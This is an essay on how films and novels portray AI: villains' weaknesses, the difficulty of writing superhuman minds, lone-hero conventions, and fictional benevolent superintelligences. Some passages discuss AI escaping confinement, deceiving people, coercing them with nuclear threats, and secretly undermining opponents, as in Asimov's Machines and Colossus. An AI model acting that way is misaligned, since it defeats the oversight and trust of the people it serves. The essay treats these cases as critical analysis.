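| Explaining the plan aloud | *Terminator Salvation* (2009) | Skynet tells a cyborg that it made him as bait, and he tears out its control chip and changes sides |

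A single core is the most realistic of these, since plenty of real software runs in one place and stops when somebody cuts the power. It also matters to the plot. In *Terminator 3* (2003), the heroes look for Skynet's core but discover that there isn't one, because Skynet runs on ordinary computers everywhere, and they fail to prevent the nuclear war.

The paradox is the least realistic weakness. A program can get stuck in a loop, but engineers prevent that by setting a time limit, and a chatbot in 2026 can discuss the liar paradox at length. The blind spot about love is also outdated. An AI trained on human writing has been trained on an enormous amount about love and sacrifice, and it would not need to feel love to predict that a mother will run back into a burning house for her child. Human villains gloat because they want to be admired, but an AI that only wanted results would have no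 reason to.

### Abilities the AI does not use

An AI can also lose by failing to use an ability the story has already given it. In *2001: A Space Odyssey*, HAL kills Poole by taking control of his space pod while he is outside it. Bowman goes out in another pod to recover the body. HAL wants to get rid of Bowman too, but leaves him in control of his pod, and Kubrick never explains why. In the novel, Clarke gave HAL a better plan. It opens the airlocks and lets the air out of the ship while Bowman is on board. Clarke then had to put an emergency shelter, with oxygen and a spacesuit, within Bowman's reach.

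The robots of *The Electric State* (2025) rebel in an alternative 1990s and seem about to win, because they feel no pain and have no fear of death. Then, as Den of Geek's *The Electric State Confirms How Sci-FI Stories Use A.I. Characters Must Change* (2025) recounts, a scientist invents a headset that lets people put their minds into mechanical bodies, and the humans win. The headset removes the robots' advantage but creates a weakness, since an army of remotely controlled bodies depends on its signal. You would expect machines in particular to think of jamming it. The network also runs on the brain of one comatose boy, but the robots lose the war without exploiting this. Because they are only about as clever as the people they fight, the writers could make the two sides equal simply by giving the humans metal bodies too.

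The AI in *Mission: Impossible – The Final Reckoning* (2025), called the Entity, is harder to make beatable because it is close to all-powerful. It has filled the world's screens with false information that sets countries against each other (WBUR, 2025), and it has seized every nuclear arsenal except the American one, according to GamesRadar+'s guide to the ending. It plans to sit out the nuclear war in an underground vault in South Africa. The hero, Ethan Hunt, and his team infect it with malware and lure it into a small optical drive designed to look exactly like the vault (Dexerto's guide). A pickpocket named Grace then pulls out the drive with the Entity inside.

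The Entity excels at making fakes that fool everyone, yet it falls for one here. It could have sent a copy of itself ahead to check. Grace has to trap it within 100 milliseconds. People usually need about twice that long just to react to a flash of light, while an ordinary processor can carry out hundreds of millions of instructions in 100 milliseconds. So the writers let a human win a contest of speed, the kind a computer should win most easily.

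According to SlashFilm's account of the ending, the plan had a "one in a trillion" chance of working. If we take the figure literally, the Entity wins in almost every version of these events, and the writers chose to film an exception. Most of the suspense comes from physical danger. The BFI's review notes that although Hunt's adversary is AI, his nemesis has always been gravity. The audience can worry about a man hanging off an aeroplane without believing that he is cleverer than the Entity.

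No Film School's *Should You Write a Movie with AI as the Antagonist?* counts the film among several recent flops with AI villains, and says audiences don't care when characters warn that the Entity is too smart to outthink. That may be because viewers hear about its intelligence far more often than they see it.

### The story that Campbell turned down

Showing the AI's intelligence is difficult because the writer has to think of its clever plan. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist, discovered this early in his career, after writing "Bookworm, Run!", a story about a chimpanzee with a computer-enhanced mind. The important sequel would have been about the first enhanced human. Vinge never wrote it, but he tried something similar. In his account, reproduced in GreaterWrong's *Vinge's Law*, the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected that attempt with a letter that began, "Sorry—you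 can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children, in disguise, or senile. Yudkowsky later restated the problem as a law that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. Anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could play chess as well as Deep Blue. A spectator who couldn't predict its moves might still be quite confident that it would win. This is a problem for a thriller writer, who needs to know the moves and keep the audience guessing about the result.

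Vinge came to think that the problem affected the whole genre. He used the word "singularity" for the point at which minds greater than ours make the future impossible to foresee. In a 1983 article quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, so that the world would still be intelligible. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) described an "opaque wall across the future" that writers of hard science fiction, which tries to stay consistent with known science, kept running into. In a later addition to the essay, he admitted that these writers had tricks for keeping superhuman machines away from their plots.

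Vinge's best-known trick is in *A Fire Upon the Deep*, where superhuman intelligence is impossible in some parts of the galaxy. In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, he called this a "magical assumption" he had made to get around the limits on what he could write. The lack of superintelligence in most of his galaxy is therefore no evidence about whether engineers can build it.

### A superior mind seen from outside

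Writers can get around some of this. The novelist Larry Niven has pointed out that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. But this only makes the character faster. Vinge called a mind that is merely fast "weakly superhuman", and doubted that a dog's mind, sped up to live through a thousand years, would reach any human insight.

Yudkowsky, whose advice GreaterWrong summarises, lists three other tricks. An author can plant whatever the character will need in earlier chapters, choose only puzzles the character can solve, or decree that a plan that sounds good will work. He thinks these make a character somewhat cleverer than the author, but not without effort from the author.

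James Wallace Harris, who writes the blog Classics of Science Fiction, called Campbell's verdict silly in a 2025 post. We can study a dog's senses and work out what it perceives, even though we can't know what it is like to be a dog. Harris thinks writers can likewise describe a superior mind by what it perceives and does. His examples include Nancy Kress's *Beggars in Spain*, about people who need less sleep, and Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation turns a janitor into a genius who learns languages quickly.

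Those are good examples, but the characters are all near the top of the human range or slightly beyond it. Harris himself finds the transformed humans in Clarke's novels almost impossible to imagine, which is close to what Campbell said. People studying dogs also have an easier task than dogs studying people. A dog may notice that its owner goes out and comes back with food without being able to work out how a supermarket operates.

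A novelist could describe only the results of the AI's actions, much as one can write about a chess champion without printing any games. Markets collapse, a minister resigns, and nobody in the book finds out how the AI did it. This is probably the most honest way to write about a mind smarter than the author's. But the novelist still chooses the results, so the book isn't evidence of whether a real AI could achieve them.

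### Does fiction overrate intelligence?

A story makes intelligence look more powerful than it is when its author simply decides that a clever-sounding plan works. Timothy B. Lee makes a version of this complaint in *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots* (Understanding AI, 2024). In *The Imitation Game*, a film about Alan Turing, Turing has an idea in a bar, runs back to his machine and breaks the German codes in less than three minutes. His team in the film has about six people. In reality, thousands worked at Bletchley Park, where the British broke the codes, and hundreds more built the machines.

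Lee thinks people who predict an AI takeover repeat the film's mistake of assuming that one sufficiently brilliant mind could do what in practice takes thousands of people. He also expects the defenders to have their own AIs. A person playing chess against the best software will lose, but the match is much fairer if that person has equally good software.

This view has a precedent in J. D. Beresford's *The Hampdenshire Wonder* (1911), which is generally considered the first novel about superhuman intelligence, according to a Ted Chiang essay quoted by (Roughly) Daily. Its genius is a boy with an enormous head, and another character warns him that an ignorant world can always fall back on brute force. The boy comes to a bad end without anyone having to outwit him.

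Vinge argued that an AI that thinks much faster than people could escape confinement. He compared it to you being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly than you do. He had little doubt that you would find a way out, given years of your own time, and an hour of theirs would give you about 114 years. But thinking faster would not speed up deliveries, so if your plan needed a part that takes six weeks to arrive, you would wait more than 100,000 years of your own time for it.

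How much this protects people depends on how much of the AI's plan is physical. Stealing passwords, for example, takes very little physical work. An AI might also get around a shortage of labor by hiring people, deceiving them or running many copies of itself. The defenders' AIs would help only if they were roughly as capable as the attacker and still did what the defenders asked. Lee expected people to keep the big decisions and leave the small ones to AI. That remains possible, though by 2026 many people were letting AI agents work for hours without checking each step. His argument gives good reason to doubt that intelligence alone guarantees victory, but much weaker reason to expect that people would win.

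Even if Lee is right, the films don't show the kind of resistance he describes. A bank would freeze the AI's account, or a supplier would question an odd order, and the plan would fail early and without much drama. The Entity gets past all such checks and captures nearly every nuclear weapon outside the United States before it falls for a decoy. The writers needed it to succeed and then be defeated, but someone who agrees with Lee should find the success hard to believe, and someone who agrees with Vinge should doubt the defeat.

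### When the machine wins

A few writers do let the machine win, which is easier to write when the victory is small. No Film School advises screenwriters to scale down, citing HAL, which was at odds only with its own crew, and *Ex Machina*, which was just as intimate. A human screenwriter can work out how Ava, the AI in *Ex Machina*, would outwit two men in a house.

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives Colossus, a computer inside a mountain, control of its nuclear missiles. Colossus joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and threatens to launch missiles if people disobey. Scientists try to overload it, and it has those responsible shot. Others secretly disarm the missiles one by one, which seems to work until Colossus reveals that it knew and blows up missiles in their silos. At the end it announces that it rules the world and tells its designer, Forbin, that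 he will come to love it.

The film-makers gave up the happy ending but kept the suspense by hiding how much Colossus knew. They also didn't need to invent a superhuman plan, since Colossus wins mainly because people give it control of the missiles and seal it in a mountain. A much less intelligent machine could have made the same threats. Colossus even has a sensible reason to explain its plans aloud, since a threat only works if people hear it. But the plot requires it to want living subjects, because if it simply killed everyone, the film would be over within half an hour.

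Harlan Ellison went further in "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967). A computer called AM has killed everyone except five people, whom it has tortured for 109 years. The war is already over, so the only thing left in doubt is whether the five can escape by dying. Ellison also had to make AM hate them, since otherwise it would have had no reason to keep them alive and the story would have had no human characters.

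## Why does one person decide the outcome?

In *The Terminator*, Skynet is losing the war and sends a robot back to 1984 to kill a waitress named Sarah Connor, whose future son John will lead the human resistance. The plan makes sense only if nobody else could have led the resistance. Sarah reasons the same way in *Terminator 2*. She learns that an engineer, Miles Dyson, will do the work that leads to Skynet, and goes to his house to shoot him.

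Many stories about AI depend on a lone hero, a lone inventor or both. In *The Matrix*, a prophecy foretells the coming of the hero, Neo. In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager prevents a nuclear war by getting a military computer to play noughts and crosses against itself while officers look on. The computer's inventor is a genius who has retired to an island. In the comedy *Good Luck, Have Fun, Don't Die* (2025), the inventor is a nine-year-old boy working at home, and a time traveller recruits strangers from a Los Angeles diner to install a safety protocol before the AI becomes active.

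### Following one person

Hollywood builds most of its plots this way, whatever the subject. William Luhr, a film scholar quoted on a University of Missouri–St. Louis web page, wrote that classical Hollywood films focus on one person or a small group with specific goals, which they have clearly reached or missed by the end. One goal is usually romantic and the other public, such as defeating an enemy. Richard Maltby, also quoted there, applies this to *Titanic* (1997), where the love story reaches its climax after 100 minutes, immediately before the ship hits the iceberg.

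The real *Titanic* legally carried lifeboats for only about half the people aboard. British rules from 1894 set the number of boats by a ship's tonnage, and officials had not revised them as ships grew. In the film, the heroine works out the shortage during a short conversation with the ship's designer. It would be hard to give the rules a bigger part, because actors can't perform officials leaving a table unchanged for eighteen years.

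One character's decision is much easier to stage than an institution's. If an insurer's refusal ends the danger, the film has little to show except an email. When one character decides, the audience sees what she stands to lose and watches her hesitate before she pulls the lever.

In Scientific American's *The Real Reason Fans Hate the Last Season of Game of Thrones*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci distinguishes psychological from sociological storytelling. Psychological stories explain events by what goes on inside individuals. In sociological stories, individuals also make choices, but institutions, incentives and norms shape those choices and often how the characters feel about them.

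One sign of a sociological story is that it can lose a main character and carry on. The fantasy series *Game of Thrones* killed its apparent hero at the end of the first season. Another sign is that viewers can imagine doing what the bad characters do in the same circumstances. In Tufekci's view, the series lost this quality near the end, when Daenerys, a queen who had set out to free slaves, suddenly massacred a city that had surrendered. The earlier seasons had shown how war and power were changing her, but the writers explained the massacre as a decision she made on the spot, and another character put it down to her family's blood.

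Tufekci thinks viewers find psychological stories natural because of the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's bad behaviour by their character and our own by our circumstances. For example, we might think a colleague who snaps at us is a jerk, but blame poor sleep when we snap at someone ourselves. A film in which AI goes wrong because its maker is arrogant fits this habit well.

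### Would somebody else have done it?

Tufekci also discusses whether a time traveller should kill Hitler as a baby. She says no, because another demagogue would probably have taken his place in Germany between the wars. Skynet faces the same choice with John Connor, and Sarah faces it with Dyson, but neither considers that someone else might take the dead man's place.

Nobody can test Tufekci's answer about German history, and some historians would give Hitler himself a larger part. Her argument is easier to accept for Dyson. Several companies now sell chatbots of similar ability, which would be surprising if the technology depended on one person. In the second *Terminator* film Dyson dies and his work burns, but in the third the military is building Skynet anyway, which fits her argument. The change made the story more plausible, but it is poor evidence of what the writers believed about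 technology, because the studio needed Skynet back for another sequel.

The convention is also partly a matter of fashion. In Uncanny Magazine's *The Protagonist Problem*, the novelists Ada Palmer and Jo Walton say that some characters have "protagonismos", meaning that the plot will not advance until they arrive. They argue that stories of this kind became dominant only around 1990. Before that, many bestsellers spread the power to affect events among a large cast. In Arthur Hailey's *Hotel* (1965), a desk clerk with no story of his own gives a couple a particular room, and his choice later affects who survives a disaster.

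Palmer and Walton use *Mission: Impossible* as their screen example. The television series of 1966 to 1973 was about a team, but the 1996 film was about a star with assistants. The same star was still saving the world in 2025, this time from an AI. Their history relies on well-chosen examples rather than a count, but it suggests that writers could tell popular stories about groups and mostly stopped, a change that AI does not explain.

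### The genius who builds it

*Who Makes AI?*, by Cave, Dihal and colleagues, counts the AI inventors in 1,413 films from 1920 to 2020 that earned a lot of money or won prizes. AI appeared in 142 of the films, and 86 of those showed or mentioned somebody who made it, for a total of 116 makers.

| Maker of the AI | Number |
|---|---|
| Men | 88 |
| Male robots, aliens, animals or AIs | 10 |
| Corporations led by men | 9 |
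| Women | 7 |
| Female non-humans, including a corporation led by an emoji | 2 |

The films portray 38 of the makers (33%) as geniuses, and all but one of those 38 are male. Fourteen makers were remarkable as children. Tony Stark, the hero of *Iron Man* (2008), designed a circuit board at four, and later in the series he solves time travel in one night. In 19 of the 86 films, a male creator builds a humanlike AI to satisfy a personal longing, for example to replace someone he has lost or to make an ideal lover. An audience can follow that motive, as it can follow a robot's resentment.

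Only 9 of the 116 makers, or 8%, are female. Unusually, this can be compared with real figures. Women make up 22% of the AI workforce, a rate that would give about 26 female makers. But the study also reports that women are only 12% of authors at leading AI conferences, which may be a better comparison for characters who invent things. That rate would give about 14, and the gap between 14 and 9 could easily be chance. Both figures are recent, while the films go back to before AI was a profession. How far the films exaggerate the shortage of women therefore depends on which real group their inventors represent.

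Cave and colleagues were studying gender rather than how often inventors work alone, but they counted 116 makers in 86 films, or between one and two per film. That figure could be a little low if a character who returns in sequels counts once. The AI is a corporate product in 32 films, and in 10 of these no individual scientist is in charge. The military makes the AI in another 10 films. So the lone genius is common but not universal, and often works inside a company. Nathan in *Ex Machina* owns a huge search engine firm, but he builds Ava by himself in a house that visitors can reach only by helicopter.

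The lone inventor is a much older figure than AI. Surveys in the second half of the twentieth century found that people pictured scientists working alone in isolated laboratories, and *Frankenstein 2.0* traces this image back to medieval ideas about alchemists. One of the first robots in cinema, in *Metropolis* (1927), is built by Rotwang, a tormented inventor whom *From Mary Shelley to Netflix* describes as the archetypal mad scientist. Film-makers inherited this figure from stories about alchemy and would have used it regardless of how engineers built AI.

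Some real inventors resemble the ones on screen, perhaps because they imitate those characters. In the University of Cambridge's *Cinema has helped 'entrench' gender inequality in AI*, Stephen Cave says that Elon Musk and other influential technologists have deliberately modelled themselves on characters such as Iron Man. If he is right, the resemblance doesn't show that the films were accurate.

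### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, employed about 4,500 people in 2026. It relies on investors for money and on other companies for chips and data centres, and its rivals have much the same needs. Legislatures and standards bodies set some of the rules. The European Commission proposed the European Union's AI Act in April 2021, and a parliament of some 700 members and the governments of 27 countries then argued over it. ChatGPT appeared halfway through, so they added rules for models of that kind. The Act came into force in August 2024 and leaves many technical details to standards committees.

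Even the most dramatic episode in OpenAI's history depended on many people. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, after senior colleagues raised concerns about his handling of safety, among other things. Employees and investors objected, and the head of Microsoft, a major investor and supplier of computing, mediated. Altman was back by 22 November. The board had the legal power to dismiss him but could not make the decision last.

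Luca Guadagnino's film *Artificial* is about these events, and ScreenAnarchy's *New York 2026 Review* (2026) dates its cinema release to December 2026. The critics who saw it in October mostly described a film about one man, although the real dispute also involved a board, a workforce and a very large investor. Zacharek (2026), in *'Artificial' Is a Hugely Entertaining Movie About Despair for the Future*, calls it a portrait of Altman and the rise of OpenAI. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* (2026) describes the film's Altman as a manipulative Bond villain. Ryan (2026), in *In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, compares the character to the crooked stockbroker in *The Wolf of Wall Street*, except that this one is in charge of the future of humanity.

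### What the convention hides

Stories exaggerate how much the outcome would change if someone else were in the hero's or the inventor's place. They make the outcome depend on courage and character at one moment, and leave out the incentives, competition and routine decisions that would have led most people in that place to act the same way.

Suppose three companies are each about to release a powerful AI, and the managers all think it needs six months of testing. Customers will sign long contracts with whoever releases first. Each manager expects the others to cut their testing short, so all three release after one month, though they would all have preferred that everyone take six. If a braver manager ran one of the companies, she would insist on the full six months and lose the contracts, and the other two systems would still go out after one month. A film about her would end on the night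 she stops the launch. A law requiring six months of testing would do much more, as would insurers who refused to cover anything less, but neither would give a film's main character much to do.

She might still matter if she told a legislator what she knew, or persuaded the other managers to sign an agreement. Individuals often make a difference by changing the rules for everyone, which takes longer than one night.

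Someone who takes the convention seriously will blame a bad leader and look for the wrong remedy, a better leader. Tufekci thinks we could replace the head of any large technology company without getting dramatically different results, unless the incentives changed too. Liability law would change those incentives, but it is among the lessons that Noessel found missing from film and television.

Palmer and Jo Walton worry that the convention may lead people who don't feel like heroes to decide that voting and organising are pointless, and people who do to decide that rules are for others. During the COVID pandemic, Palmer helped universities write guidelines for making courses easier on students. Most of the instructors said they liked the guidelines but hadn't followed them because their own course was special. It would be worrying if people who run AI companies thought this way about safety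 rules. But the instructors could have made the same excuse without any influence from stories, and Palmer and Walton concede that stories may be a very small cause.

Institutions get so little attention for commercial as well as dramatic reasons. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars about AI stories, including those told by the news media and technology companies. They concluded that stories about AI in everyday life often lose out because they are less sensational and so attract less advertising money. This conclusion rests on the opinions of specialists, who may overestimate public interest in their subject.

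### When one person does have the power

The convention has some truth in it, because a few people hold unusual power over AI. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta. A leader like that can decide how much to spend on safety, or whether to release a model that worries the staff. OpenAI's five days can also support the convention, since the employees and investors wanted one particular person back. Nobody found out how the company would have behaved under someone else.

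Some real events also resemble the end of a thriller. In September 1983, a few months after *WarGames* came out, a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and reported it as one. His judgement may have mattered enormously, though his superiors might have held back even if he had reported an attack.

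These cases justify stories about powerful people more than the usual plot. A company's leader makes most decisions about AI over years of budgeting and hiring, under pressure from competitors, rather than in a single evening. The leader's power also comes from arrangements such as a class of shares with extra votes, which investors accepted and a legislature could restrict. Petrov had a decision to make because other people had designed a system that put one tired officer between a faulty satellite and a nuclear war. The satellite is the place to start for anyone hoping to prevent another false alarm, although a film would naturally focus on Petrov's nerve.

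The convention that one person decides the outcome could become more accurate. OpenAI's employees had influence in 2023 because the company could not run without them. If AI systems took over most of their work, a leader would need the consent of far fewer people, and the outcome would depend more on that leader's character.

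## How do stories keep people important beside a benevolent superintelligence?

A hero can decide the outcome only if there is something left to decide. Suppose the shipping company's superintelligence is benevolent and far better than people at bringing about what is good for them. A captain has a brave plan for getting her ship through a storm, but she doesn't need it, because the AI predicted the storm's path nine days ago and sent the ship around it. Her marriage is in trouble too, but the AI will give her excellent advice if she asks. She has a good life, but a novelist would struggle to build a plot from it.

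Writers have found several ways to give someone like the captain something to do. They can set the plot somewhere the AI has not reached, have the AI leave, make its rule a secret for somebody to uncover, or turn its kindness into the threat. Each device relies on assumptions the writer needed for the plot but may not have believed.

### The borders of the Culture

The Culture, the setting of ten books by the novelist Iain M. Banks, is a galaxy-wide society of some thirty trillion people, with no money and no laws. Superintelligent AIs called Minds run its ships and many of the artificial habitats where most people live. In *A few notes on The Culture* (1994), Banks describes human work there as indistinguishable from play and ranks the people on a ship somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites.

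The Culture novels spend little time on people simply enjoying life in the Culture. Banks said this "would be boring to write and read about" (*In conversation with David Conyers*, 2011), so he wrote about the edges, where the Culture meddles in less advanced civilisations. In *The Player of Games* (1988), a bored champion of board games travels to a cruel empire that uses an enormously complicated game to fill its high offices, including the throne. His success helps to bring the empire down, as the Culture's Minds had planned when they manipulated him into going.

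Banks created the Culture to suit a plot. In Publishers Weekly's *The Broadest of Canvases* (2012), he said he wanted Zakalwe, a ruthless, damaged character he first wrote about in 1974, to be working for the good guys. The Culture "grew around that requirement". Its secret service, Special Circumstances, sometimes does bad things for good ends. In GamesRadar's *From The Archives*, Banks said he didn't accept that anyone ever has to do this, and wished the Culture lived up to that principle better. So his fictional utopia behaves worse than he thought a good society should. When io9 asked why the Culture books always had a war in them, he said it was because he needed tension and conflict.

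A reader who has finished all ten books therefore knows a lot about a tiny and unusual part of the Culture. The books also depend on human agents being useful at the border, which is doubtful when a Mind can make itself a body that looks human. Banks saw this problem. *Consider Phlebas* (1987) mentions a few people whose intuition rivals the Minds' predictions, but he told GamesRadar in *Interview Iain M Banks, Part Two* that this was a silly idea after thousands of years of AI, and he dropped it. In his essay, he explains that people in the Culture hate to feel useless and need the good works at the border to feel "vicariously useful". The novels need that work for much the same reason, because it gives their human characters something useful to do.

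In *Excession* (1996), Banks tried making the Minds the main characters, and Fetlińska notes in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* that the human plot became secondary. But much of the book consists of messages in which the Minds gossip and scheme like very clever people, because a human had to write their lines.

The larger assumption is that the Minds are kind. Banks argues in the essay that an AI would find it boring to fill the universe with copies of itself, and that AIs might well agree to help the civilisation that made them. He also says that Culture AIs are designed to enjoy existence. But copying itself would bore an AI only if it cared about novelty, and under Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, it might not. Banks left out the history of how the Culture began, which he thought too complicated to tell there, so the essay doesn't show how to build a Mind.

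### AIs that leave, and AIs that rule quietly

In the film *Her* (2013), Theodore writes other people's love letters for a living. Samantha, the operating system he loves, sorts through his letters and finds a publisher for them. She could go on improving his life indefinitely, but she and the other operating systems leave for somewhere she can't explain, and Theodore has to turn to his human friends.

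This ending works only if all the AIs leave and nobody can make another soon afterwards, although the company that sold them presumably still has the software. Samantha also has to care about people and yet leave them with their illnesses. Kindness might lead an AI to withhold some help, much as a good teacher lets a pupil struggle with a sum, but it would not explain leaving people to die of cancer when the AI could cure it before it left.

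Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" (1950) keeps the AIs in charge and makes people the detectives. In 2052, four Machines manage the world's economy. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, notices small errors, such as a slight overproduction of steel and a canal behind schedule. He questions the head of each region and then consults Susan Calvin, the robot psychologist. She concludes that the Machines are making these errors on purpose, and that each one slightly reduces the influence of someone in a movement against them. The Machines believe that humanity would be worse off without them, and they keep quiet because the truth would hurt people's pride. Byerley finds this horrible, but Calvin thinks it may be wonderful.

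This is an AI takeover, but Calvin welcomes it. Her reasoning depends on the Machines' built-in law against harming people. Without that law, Byerley's evidence would not help her judge their motives, since machines that wanted power for its own sake would also weaken their opponents and say nothing. The device is hard to use twice, because once Calvin has explained everything, Byerley has nothing left to do.

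### Kindness as the threat

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a small town with instructions to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They take over the housework and the driving, and then forbid anything that might cause an injury. They operate on the brains of people who remain unhappy. Their inventor tries to destroy them and fails, and after they operate on him, he is delighted with them. The hero, Underhill, tells them he is happy too, and sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

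An online article about *With Folded Hands* quotes Williamson on the story's origin. He had written a fragment about an astronaut with a robot companion that extremes of gravity and temperature could not hurt, and it made him feel how inferior people are to machines in many ways. This worry is subtler than the one in the finished story, because the astronaut might feel useless even if the companion never stopped anyone from doing anything. In the finished story, the humanoids take away people's tools and lock the doors, which gives Underhill an opponent and the reader someone to blame.

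It also makes the story easy to read as being about people. An overprotective government could replace the humanoids without much change to the argument. The Libertarian Futurist Society gave the story an award in 2018, and Stoddard wrote the society's appreciation of it, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of “benevolence”*.

Two later works, both published free online, give people far more of what they want. In Roger Williams's *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect* (2002), a computer bound by a version of Asimov's laws learns to rewrite physical reality, makes everyone immortal and grants nearly every wish. Caroline, who was old and dying before the change, becomes famous for staging elaborate deaths, and Prime Intellect restores her after each one. Eventually she finds its inventor, and the two of them argue with Prime Intellect until it breaks down. Caroline and the inventor end up apparently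 alone on an Earth without technology, where what they do has consequences again. The novel presents this as a kind of recovery, though nobody asked the billions of other people, many of whom were presumably happy as they were.

*Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is about CelestAI, an AI built for an online game based on *My Little Pony* with the goal of satisfying people's values through friendship and ponies. It is not allowed to move anyone's mind into its simulation without consent, so people still have a decision to make and the story has a plot. But CelestAI is extremely good at getting consent, and nearly everyone eventually agrees. They become ponies, with friends and challenges that suit them perfectly, and they really are happy. CelestAI then takes the Earth apart to make more computers, and later does the same to alien civilisations that do not fit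 its definition of human.

These stories combine two complaints with different remedies. The first is that the AI has the wrong goal. The humanoids protect people's safety but ignore their freedom, and CelestAI insists that people live as ponies. Such an AI is not fully benevolent, and its designers could in principle have given it a better goal, though people who study AI risk have good reasons to think this is difficult. The second complaint is that nothing people do matters any more, which would still apply if the AI's goal were perfect. Caroline mostly faces the second problem. Underhill mostly faces the first, but he ends up in the same position as Caroline, so a reader could easily conclude that every helpful AI would leave people in that position.

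### Must a good outcome have a catch?

Nick Bostrom says that most people could list several dystopias but would have trouble naming a single utopia (*The Path to Utopia, with Nick Bostrom*, The Cognitive Revolution). Iain M. Banks told The Courier that you can't write an interesting novel about a utopia (*Author Iain M Banks on latest Culture novel Surface Detail*). None of the surveys of AI fiction counted how many stories end well for everybody. The AIs that the Japanese experts scored were mostly friendly, but a friendly household robot leaves people with plenty of problems, so it doesn't raise the difficulty Banks describes.

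We would expect good outcomes to be rare in fiction, or to come with a hidden flaw, because a writer with a flawless world has no plot. The writer has to add a flaw, whether or not a real world like it would have one. A reader who has read about dozens of these worlds may conclude that a good outcome must have a catch.

The experiments on fiction and belief did not test whether audiences learn this rule. It would be a bad rule to learn, because nothing could reassure someone who believed it. If they saw no catch, they would conclude that it was well hidden. Smallpox killed some 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination wiped it out. Nobody has had cause to regret that, although in a film the vaccine would have turned out to be doing something terrible.

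Distrust of a particular AI can still be sensible. Its developers may have given it a slightly wrong goal, or it may be behaving well only until it has more power. A person could, at least in principle, check for either problem and find that it was absent, a result that the rule that there is always a catch does not allow.

Utopias may also be scarce for reasons other than the filter. Bostrom points out that people find it hard to imagine one they would like. Removing childhood leukaemia would obviously improve the present world, but after enough improvements the result stops being attractive. He suggests that our goals depend on our present circumstances, so a very different life seems like somebody else's.

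### A problem for novelists or for everyone?

Yudkowsky used to think this was only a problem for novelists. In *Serious Stories* (2009), he writes that a good story and a good life have to meet different standards, since people can go for years without an assassin shooting at them and not find their lives emptier. But he came to suspect that he might not want to live in a future if he couldn't think of a single story about it that he would want to read. He quotes George Orwell, who wrote in 1943 that people seem able to describe happiness only as relief from effort or pain. Orwell saw happiness in the poor family to whom Charles Dickens gives a roast goose, but no gaiety in the inhabitants of fictional perfect worlds.

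Yudkowsky considers two explanations that are more favorable to utopia. Stories may need only striving, and writers may use pain because it is the easiest way to make characters strive. Or happiness may be too quiet to come across on the page, which would be a limitation of reading.

In *Amputation of Destiny*, Yudkowsky worries that the Minds in Banks's Culture novels take over from people as the main characters. People in the Culture play difficult games, but the games have no lasting consequences. If they want something, they ask a Mind, and they don't seem to get any wiser in four hundred years. Yudkowsky compares the Minds to Aslan, the lion in C. S. Lewis's *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, who defeats the White Witch with the help of four children he does not need. He asks whether we wouldn't prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without the Minds. He also doesn't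 think good works can justify people's lives in the Culture, since the Minds could do the work faster and would one day run out of victims to rescue. He would keep superintelligences from competing with people and let people grow gradually into Minds, or else create people who aren't bothered by being outdone.

In the replies to *Amputation of Destiny*, one reader objected that if people could grow into Minds, somebody would do it at once, and everyone else would be back where they started. Yudkowsky suggested that time might run at different speeds for different people, or that the fastest growers might have to live apart. Another reader thought people would stay useful through trade, because even a country that is worse at making everything can gain by specialising. A third reader used arithmetic to show that this argument fails if people and Minds need the same resources. If a Mind can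 make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year and a person can make one of either, a Mind and a person together can produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. Two Minds can produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets, so it would be better to replace the person with a second Mind.

The simplest reply came from a reader who did not expect to be the main character anyway, and would be glad to hear how the story went on. This seems right about fame, since somebody else is already better than almost everyone at whatever they do. But a mediocre cook's family still needs her cooking because the great chef is busy elsewhere, whereas a Mind would be available in her kitchen whenever she wanted it.

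In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) calls a world in which human effort serves no practical purpose "post-instrumental". According to Hammerton's (2024) review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom thinks losing paid work would be a fairly superficial problem, which a better culture of leisure could solve. He thinks the deeper problem is that effort on our own behalf would become pointless too. Tiny machines could exercise our bodies while we slept, and an AI could put a new language directly into our brains.

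Bostrom is optimistic anyway. He thinks life could contain enough pleasure and beauty to make up for any loss of meaning, and that AIs could set people challenges, which he calls artificial purpose. He also doubts that a meaningful life has to produce anything good, and thinks loving and appreciating what is good may be enough. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never works out how to weigh such pleasures against a loss of meaning, so we can't tell whether the exchange is worth making. Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* replies that people in such a future would not share Bostrom's values. It notes that even today many people would miss honour or having many descendants, which Bostrom says little about.

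Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* argues that the important failure of Bostrom's book is that none of its short stories takes place in the utopia it describes. The review considers it a fair test whether anyone can write such a story, and the reviewer is not sure of being able to. It is also unimpressed by some of the purposes Bostrom proposes, such as one person vowing to be sad unless another climbs Everest. It prefers Bostrom's passing suggestion of zones where the AI's help is switched off and a climber who falls really dies. These zones would serve the same purpose as the border in Banks's stories, but they would be inside the utopia.

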